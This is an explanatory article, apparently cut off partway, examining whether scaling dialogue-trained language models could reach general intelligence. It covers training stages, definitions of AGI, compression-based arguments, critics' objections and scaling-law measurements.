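# Does scaling dialogue-trained language models lead to general intelligence?

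## What the claim says: dialogue training, scaling and general intelligence

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational assistants that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built from language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a sequence of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to converse and carry out requests. They have also made these models much larger since 2020, and the larger models have mostly been better. Researchers disagree about whether continuing to enlarge models and train them this way will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the whole range of mental work that people do.

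Some of the best-known people in the field doubt the claim. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field was in an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and has now returned to an age of research. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the newsletter Transformer, quotes both men but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The disagreement is partly about terms, because "scaling" and "AGI" can each mean several things, and so can "language model" once engineers have attached a search engine to it.

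### How a model comes to answer a question

Take the question "How old is Rafael Nadal?", which Google's researchers used to explain one of their own systems. A language model does not look the answer up. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Training makes the predictions better by lowering the loss, the model's average surprise at the token that really came next. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the loss is

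$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Researchers often report its exponential, $e^L$, called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict web pages, books, code and conversations. The result is a base model, and a base model continues text. After the Nadal question it may produce an age. It may equally produce four more questions about tennis players, because questions on the web often come in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, show this happening with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Given a piece of code and a question about what one list in it was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and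 no answer. (They add that it does answer that question about half the time, so the ability was there and came out unreliably.)

Dialogue training turns the base model into one that replies. It starts with people writing the answers they would like to see, which the model learns to predict. The model now answers the Nadal question with a sentence that gives his age, though the age can still be wrong. In the worked example from Google, the draft reply said he was 31 when he was 35, which is the kind of mistake to expect from a network trained on text from many different years.

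The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several replies to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the prompt asks for Nadal's age, raters might favour a reply that also gives his date of birth, or one that admits it may be out of date. RLHF can teach the model to reply in these ways, but it cannot teach the model what year it is. RLHF also passes on the raters' habits. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their model hedged too much on easy questions partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

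Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human rater with a program. Suppose a model is asked how old Nadal was when he won the French Open in October 2020. He was born on 3 June 1986, so the answer is 34. The model writes out its working, the program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of working that ended in correct answers more likely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the result a form of reasoning, though not necessarily the way humans reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*, OpenAI uses this method alongside RLHF. The article says the method works best where answers are clearly right or wrong, while RLHF can be used on messier problems but does not scale as well.

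Finally, the harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In *LaMDA*, the source of the Nadal example, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) connected their model to a calculator, a translator and a search system. After drafting "31", the model wrote a query for Nadal's age, the search system returned 35, and the model rewrote its sentence. The model had learned from human examples when to send a query, so the harness is not fully separate from training. But the correct number came from a database, and whether that counts as the model's own achievement matters a lot for the definitions of AGI below.

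### Dialogue models since 2020

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google asked whether making a neural conversation model bigger was enough, or whether it needed other components. Their model, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation, with next-token prediction as its only objective. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation so far. The plain model averaged 72% on the two marks, a version with filtering and tuned sampling got 79%, and people got 86%. Across different versions of Meena, the score rose almost linearly as perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) fell, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

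The Google team concluded that increasing model size had answered their question, but it had done so only for small talk. One of their measures, whether responses made sense, was easy to score well on. In their control experiment, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% on it, which is why they also scored responses for specificity. They wrote that they did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

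LaMDA, two years later, was far larger than Meena. The biggest of its three versions had 137 billion parameters, and its training text had 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena's. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that half of that text was dialogue from public forums, so LaMDA had already been trained on a great deal of conversation before it was trained specifically for dialogue. For that further training, crowdworkers talked with the model and labelled its replies, and the model learned, without reinforcement learning, to imitate good replies and to predict the labels. In use, it generated several candidate replies, software discarded those with poor predicted safety scores, and the user received the best of the rest.

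Both size and further training improved the model. Thoppilan and colleagues found that size alone improved the quality of conversation and helped somewhat with factual support, but did little for safety. The fine-tuned model made sense in 92.3% of its replies, and they judged that a model with only pretraining might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match it. Even with fine-tuning, sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims. Google was wary of what such a system might tell people and did not turn it into a public product at the time.

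In March 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied RLHF to the general-purpose GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using a small human contribution: about 40 contractors, and some 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Raters preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT to those from a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained by much the same method from a successor to GPT-3, but did not disclose the model's size or training data.

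Reasoning models followed in late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1. They learned to write out long reasoning before answering, through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI again withheld the model's size, but the Chinese firm DeepSeek published a figure of 671 billion parameters for its R1 model, released in January 2025.

### Five quantities called scaling

A claim that scaling works may refer to growth in the model, its data, or the computation spent at any of three points. Model size is the number of parameters. Data is the amount of text the model learns from. Pretraining compute depends on both, and on how often the text is reused, since a standard network needs roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes. Meena, for example, had a dataset of 61 billion tokens but went through it 164 times in training, processing about 10 trillion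 tokens in all. By the six-operations rule, its pretraining compute was of the same order of magnitude as that of GPT-3, which had 67 times as many parameters.

Reinforcement learning requires compute beyond that used for pretraining, and the amount used to be tiny. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second). Training on example answers took 4.9 more and reinforcement learning took 60, together under 2% of the pretraining compute. A firm can multiply such a small amount many times over before it rivals pretraining, so progress from this source may be quick for a while and is weak evidence about what larger pretraining runs would do.

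Compute used while answering differs from the other kinds of scaling because it is needed again for every reply. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Meena already used a simple form of it, sampling 20 replies and keeping the one that the model rated most probable. In the published example, LaMDA could run up to four searches before it answered, and a reasoning model may write many pages of working.

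"Scaling" is also used more loosely to include better algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year computing hardware gets about 1.5 times better value, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. They multiply these to get 11.25 and round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". This is a reasonable quantity for forecasters to track, but it counts an improved algorithm as more scale, so someone who thinks research matters more than size could accept the same number.

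### Definitions of AGI

The most influential definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the other definitions compared in Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence*, the charter's definition mentions economic value and requires machines to outperform people, not just match them. It does not exclude physical work. Principles that OpenAI published in 2026 give AGI less prominence, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports.

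*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines several levels instead of a single threshold. It grades performance and generality separately, excludes physical tasks, and counts what a system could do whether or not anybody has deployed it. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the Competent level but describe that level as median human performance. That is a lower standard, because the median skilled adult in translation or radiology can translate Portuguese or read an X-ray, which the median person cannot do.

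In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) based their definition on the psychology of human intelligence. An AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They split cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory behind most modern intelligence tests, made each worth ten points, and graded two OpenAI models.

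| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Thirty points in two years is a large rise, but ten of them came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked as tested. The score for storing new memories did not change. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and they warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90 points and still have no lasting memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, finds that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves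 open whether it is enough for a system to perform when a person prompts it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels paper from Google, also sets out a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging general AI, which in their terms made it a weak form of AGI already. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time, scored 27 out of 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and no one could have said that it outperformed people at most paid work, as OpenAI's charter requires. The definitions can also disagree about much stronger systems. Imagine an assistant that forgets everything between sessions but keeps excellent notes through its harness and does most jobs better than the people who now hold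 them. It would satisfy the charter but score only 90 points, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard outside search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a missing ability. (Fetching Nadal's age from a database is a small example of such a workaround.) A system that scored 100 would match a very capable educated adult but might still do worse than the professionals in most occupations.

In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was close with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. George Musser collected reactions in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, says Astra only does faster what he could do himself. Joscha Bach, another veteran, says a truly intelligent system would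 not need to read the entire internet. They could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Where a source doesn't define AGI, the term here means a system that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, which is close to the Competent rung.

### Three versions of the claim

The strict version of the claim is that larger pretraining plus dialogue training is sufficient for AGI. It extends the Meena question from small talk to all other tasks, and LeCun's remark about "just" scaling applies directly to it. This version is hard to test now because the leading firms also train their flagship models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so a good result from a current product does not show that pretraining and dialogue training alone produced it.

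The broad version adds that kind of reinforcement learning, along with tools and longer reasoning while the system answers. Anyone who accepts the strict version must also accept the broad one, because it allows these additions without requiring them, but someone can accept the broad version and reject the strict one. The broad version is closer to what the firms are doing. However, if every new component counts as part of the recipe, no failure of the old recipe can refute the claim. A reasonable place to draw the line is at lasting memory that updates the model's parameters. Transformer describes present models as frozen once their training ends. A system that kept learning from its own experience would fall outside the broad version as defined here, even if it still contained a language model.

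In the indirect version of the claim, something may be missing from scaled-up models, but they will do the research that finds it. OpenAI comes close to this in *Built for broad benefit*, where it expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Pachocki told Nature that autonomous research, along with commercial results, is closest to what he had always felt AGI to be. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish autonomous research from AGI. They call an AI that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself "Recursive AI", and they note that it could arrive before or after AGI. The indirect version requires it to arrive first. The models would need to be good at only one demanding profession, but their discoveries would have to come faster than the remaining problems get harder, and Genewein and colleagues think nobody can yet predict whether that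 will happen. If such models did find a different architecture that reached AGI, of the kind LeCun wants to build, he would have been right about scaling language models and the indirect version would also be true.

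## Theoretical arguments: can learning to predict text produce general intelligence?

Nobody can yet test how far scaling will go, so researchers on both sides also argue from theory. The case for scaling starts with a theorem about data compression and derives an ideal agent that could do well at any task a computer can describe. Those steps are mathematical, but the next one, substituting a trained network for the ideal predictor, is a conjecture. Most objections concern that substitution or the assumption that text is enough to learn from.

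### Prediction as compression

Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. They can use short codes for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and longer codes for the rest. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can be shorter, on average, than the entropy of the source, and a code built from the true probabilities comes very close to that limit.

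*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding, the standard way to compress text with a predictive model, using the message "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible letters in proportion to their probabilities. The example model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the first letter narrows the interval to 0–0.45. It gives I a probability of 0.6 after A, which narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36. The coder repeats this for each remaining letter. The better the model predicts the letters, the wider the final interval and the fewer binary digits needed to identify it. A receiver with the same model reverses the steps to recover the message.

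Summed over a whole text, these code lengths equal the loss defined earlier times the number of tokens, converted to bits. Pretraining a language model is therefore the same as training a compressor. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. Delétang and colleagues turned gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, into a generator by treating continuations that compress well as probable.

The argument that a good compressor would be intelligent starts from the fact that a procedure can take up far less space than a table of its results. There are about eight million products of a four-digit and a three-digit number, so a network of limited size will predict lines like "3,847 × 216 = 830,952" better if training has given it a procedure for multiplying. Supporters of scaling extend this argument to everything people write about. The next move in a chess record is easier to predict for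 someone who can work out the position on the board, and the next line of a patient's notes is easier for someone who knows medicine. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining (2025)*, which tries to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network, traces its inspiration to the Hutter Prize. The prize goes to people who compress a file of Wikipedia text the most, on the premise that compressing information is equivalent to intelligence.

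Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor in 1964. Take every program that could serve as a predictor, give a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and add up their predictions for a text $x$:

$$S(x)=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,q(x).$$

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every program $q$

$$-\log_2 S(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q).$$

If a 1,000-bit program describes the source perfectly, Solomonoff's mixture needs at most 1,000 more bits than that program to encode the text, however long the text is, because identifying the source is a one-time overhead.

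Marcus Hutter, who set up the prize, built an ideal agent called AIXI on top of this predictor. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and starts by giving simpler ones higher probability. It updates those probabilities as it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, explain that AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent can expect more reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, but another agent may do better in a particular environment.

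No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining approximates universal compression under limited resources, that the approximation improves with scale, and that planning can be added around it. They say their arguments are "neither complete nor conclusive".

### From the ideal predictor to a trained network

Solomonoff's guarantee covers every source that a computer could simulate, but a trained network has no such guarantee. Its loss is an average over a particular collection of text in which every token counts equally, so a poor guess at a conjunction can raise the loss as much as a wrong diagnosis. Multiplication makes up a tiny part of that text, so a network could reach a low loss by learning style, common facts and stock phrases without learning the procedure for multiplying. Whether it learns the procedure depends on the architecture,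 the data and the training method, and only experiments can show whether it has.

Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of greyscale photographs and snippets of recorded speech, each about 2,000 bytes long. It shrank the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, shrank the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, shrank the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's parameters did not change during the test, so it adapted to the unfamiliar data from context alone. Much smaller networks that the team had trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images. Chinchilla's size, its broader training data, or both made it a more general predictor, but this comparison can't separate the two effects.

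Those figures leave out the size of the compressor. Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but its parameters occupy 14 gigabytes. Together, the compressed text and the parameters take up about 14 times as much space as the original. This seems to weaken the analogy with Solomonoff's weights, which favour short programs, though the test is harsh because it counts the full size of a model trained on terabytes against one gigabyte of text. Delétang and colleagues point out that one can instead count the short training script and let the model learn as it compresses.

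In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei claim that ordinary training leads towards Solomonoff's predictor. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim reply in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) that lowering the loss fits the probabilities in the training data, and that nothing in this objective weights programs by their length. They also say that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the network starts with a prior close to Solomonoff's, which is most of what Wan and Mei needed to prove.

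Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 saved models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a defined set of 177,591 programs. They compared each model with a simple rule that predicts the next symbol from how often each symbol has appeared so far. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gave this rule a tenth of its weight could never fall more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. They found no sign that size or post-training brought models closer to the ideal.

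This is strong evidence against the claim that language models perform Solomonoff induction, but weaker evidence against the claim that they could become generally intelligent. The tested models were much smaller than the largest ones and ran at reduced numerical precision, and digit streams are very different from the text they had learned to predict. People are also generally intelligent without performing Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may learn real algorithms internally, but deny that its training objective guarantees this.

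Even people who hold the compression view have no theory that links a model's loss to the specific abilities it will have. Jakub Pachocki, in *OpenAI's Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, and most of what follows as eliciting abilities the compressor already has. He also says it was not clear in advance that the abilities OpenAI has seen would appear at the losses where they did.

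### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then simpler methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, overtook them by a wide margin. Sutton advised researchers to stop building in what people think they know and to work on methods that keep improving as computation grows.

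Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay, which gives a reason to distrust claims that AGI needs some hand-designed module for grammar or common sense. But the essay doesn't show that every method improves indefinitely with more computation, or that next-token prediction does. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in chess however much computing power one supplies, and that the gains came from searching more efficiently. Sutton himself is sceptical about language models, and on his reading the lesson may turn out to count against them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they were partly a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

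### Form and meaning

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form (marks on a page, for example) and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention. Because the training text contains only form, they argue, the relation is missing from the data, and more text of the same kind would not supply it.

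Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It knows nothing of life on land but is very good at statistics, and after listening for a long time it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer because it has never come across sticks or bears. In another example, a system reads a vast amount of Java code without ever seeing a program run, and then has to predict a new program's output.

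One reply is that form carries much information about what produced it. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) appeals to the history of physics as evidence on whether a learner with suitable inductive biases (built-in preferences for some patterns over others) could learn to predict physical processes. In a small-scale experiment, reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the moves it predicted changed to match. But Othello is a tiny closed world, and the result doesn't show how far the same thing happens with medicine or carpentry.

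A second reply is that developers no longer train models on form alone. Many models learn from both images and text. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, developers also run the model's code and feed the result back into training, and the Java example left out such results. Bender and Koller acknowledged that training with data of this kind could teach a model some meaning.

Current assistants also give sensible answers about bears and sticks. One can still argue that they don't understand the words, but the definitions of AGI given earlier concern what a system can do. If performing well requires understanding, good performance is some evidence of understanding.

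*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that token prediction leaves models without grounding, causal reasoning or goal-directed behaviour, and that these limits come from the architecture, not from size. The paper mostly asserts these claims. Token prediction specifies a model's input and output but places few restrictions on the computation in between.

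### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to judging intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building the solution in or by supplying unlimited practice. Skill at the task then tells us about the developer's budget. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. Leaving out the weights in his full formula, the idea is roughly

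$$\text{intelligence}\;\sim\;\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

If one chess program reaches master level after fifty million games and another, starting with no more knowledge, reaches the same level after five hundred, the second is far more intelligent by this measure. The measure divides skill by the experience used to acquire it, so a language model that has read more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes scores low for its level of skill.

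How efficiently a model learns compared with a person depends on how we count pretraining. A trained model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that OpenAI dates to GPT-3. The model looks inefficient if the trillions of words it was trained on count as experience, but much more efficient if pretraining counts as something like evolution and schooling combined, which people also receive before anyone tests them.

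Chollet's definition also differs from the goal most firms have set. A system that learned every existing occupation would satisfy OpenAI's charter, however inefficiently it learned them. Learning efficiency matters in practice when examples are scarce, such as when a new job appears, a company has its own odd procedures, or a scientist is the first person to meet a problem. A system that needed thousands of examples each time would fall short of a skilled person at such work.

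### LeCun on the senses, planning and compounding errors

Yann LeCun's first argument is about data. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic nerve fibres carry some 10 bytes a second each:

$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2{,}000{,}000\times 10\approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}.$$

He put the training text of a large language model at around $10^{13}$ bytes, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. So a small child has taken in far more data than the model. Most of the child's data is about how the physical world behaves, and people never write much of that down.

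The raw byte count overstates the difference, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and most of the bytes carry little new information. People who are blind from birth also become as intelligent as anyone else. But LeCun's point about unwritten knowledge still holds, especially for physical work. He doesn't think adding video to pretraining is a simple fix, because a model can't list every possible next frame and assign each a probability, as it can with the tokens in its vocabulary. He proposes predicting an abstract summary of what comes next and ignoring unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves.

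His second argument is that intelligent action requires planning, which means predicting the consequences of several possible actions and then choosing among them. A plain language model commits to one token at a time and spends about the same computation on each. External software can add some of the missing search. Qureshi and colleagues cite Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, evaluates them and backtracks. It raised GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. This method suits puzzles because a bad branch is fairly easy to recognise. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far reinforcement learning teaches models to plan internally, and say today's models still struggle to make reliable decisions in interactive environments.

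LeCun's third argument, which he presented in talks in 2023, is that a longer answer is less likely to be correct. He assumed that each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the answer. An answer of $n$ steps is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of success is 37% at 1,000 steps and about 0.005% at 10,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

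The weak assumption is that one error ruins everything. People make mistakes constantly in long projects and finish them anyway, because they notice and go back. If a system repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, its chance of success becomes $(1-e(1-r))^n$. With $e=0.001$ and 99% of errors repaired:

| Steps | No repair | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
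| 100,000 | practically zero | 37% |

With repair, the decline is still exponential, but it occurs on tasks a hundred times as long, and better repair would move it to even longer tasks.

The independence assumption matters too. If a system never fails on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 0.002 per step on the other half, its average error rate is still 0.001, but it completes about 50% of all tasks at 10,000 steps. One error can also make later errors more likely, because a model may build on a false statement it has already written.

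For his argument to work, LeCun would have to show that bigger models and more training can't reduce the rate of unrepaired errors below a certain level. To have a better-than-even chance of completing 10,000 steps without an unrepaired error, a model needs a rate below about 7 in 100,000 per step. The formula gives no reason to think models can't reach that rate. The worry is more serious for work where mistakes are discovered much later, such as business strategy, than for software, where a failed test exposes many errors at once.

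### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, makes the most sweeping claim, that no method of learning from data can feasibly produce human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She must find a program, below a set length, that responds to situations as a person might, but it only has to do so modestly more often than random choice would. They offer a proof that this task is NP-hard. On assumptions most computer scientists accept, this means that no algorithm can solve every case in a feasible time as the cases grow. They conclude that the task must be at least as hard for real engineers, who have worse data and fewer methods.

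The proof uses a reduction, showing that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem could also solve one already known to be hard. In the known problem, someone receives sample inputs with yes-or-no labels. They are guaranteed that either some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must decide which is true. If Ingenia had a learning method that worked, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If that program beat chance, she would know the first case held, and otherwise the second. Since no feasible method solves the known problem, no such learning method can exist.

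Guerzhoy finds a flaw in how the reduction uses the word "worked". The reduction succeeds only if Ingenia's method works on every pattern of data that a computer can generate efficiently, including the output of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. But she only has to learn from human behaviour, which is one highly structured pattern, so her method could work for that even if it failed on cryptographic output.

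He adds that replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, would leave the mathematics unchanged. Neural networks have classified those photographs well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm, so that human behaviour includes the hard cases after all. He replies that people have limited working memory and often use pen and paper, and that a record of their intermediate steps could make their behaviour easier to learn. A successful repair would also have to define "human-like" mathematically and allow for inductive biases that happen to suit the task, as those of convolutional networks suit photographs. These objections don't prove that human behaviour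 is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that they do.

### Which arguments bear on which version of the claim

The objections from form and planning are strongest against the strict version, in which a model has only pretraining and dialogue training. The broad version also lets it run code, search among alternatives and check its work before submitting it. Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptical, make a similar distinction. They say the newest systems from the leading firms are no longer purely statistical language models and are better, though still limited, candidates for discovering general rules.

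The compression argument most directly supports pretraining, but recent history doesn't neatly fit the strict version. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's loss figures as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models, with pretraining improving again since. This fits Pachocki's account if later training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining already created, but if it creates new ones, the compression argument explains less of the progress than it seems to.

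Chollet's argument and LeCun's point about unwritten knowledge also apply to the broad version, because tools and longer reasoning do not by themselves make a system learn efficiently from a new job. If someone repaired the intractability proof, it would apply to both versions and to the architecture LeCun wants to build, which also learns from data.

Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe, including reinforcement learning, tools and extra computation when answering, is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing ingredients they list include much longer memory, continual learning and better decision-making in interactive environments. They expect some of these to be necessary, but treat them as developments of the present approach rather than a break with it. If human-level AGI requires learning that keeps updating the model's parameters, the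 broad version defined earlier is false.

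## Scaling measurements: how prediction improves with size, data and compute

The compression argument gives a reason to want a lower loss, but it doesn't quantify the model size, data and compute required or the ability gained. Researchers have measured these requirements closely since 2020, and they follow a regular enough pattern that firms have planned enormous training runs around it. The relationship between loss and ability is much less regular.

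### How researchers fit a scaling law

To fit a scaling law, a team chooses one network design and one collection of text and trains many small models, changing only the number of parameters and training tokens. It then measures each model's loss on text the model hasn't trained on. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie close to a straight line, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. The team can extend the line to predict the loss of a model it hasn't trained yet. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. *Pretraining Scaling* (2026), an essay on the economics of training, attributes the billions that firms spent on larger models to this predictability.

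Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first well-known laws of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In their fit, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. They recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow about 5.5-fold and its training text only 1.8-fold. GPT-3, which OpenAI described later that year, was large for the amount of text it was trained on, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

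Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes at each training step. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

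To test their advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters (280 billion) but was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60%.

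### Working through the Hoffmann formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to their runs:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E=1.69$ is the loss that an infinitely large model with infinite data would still have, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write next. The second term, with $A=406.4$ and $\alpha=0.34$, is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third, with $B=410.7$ and $\beta=0.28$, is the extra loss from finite data.

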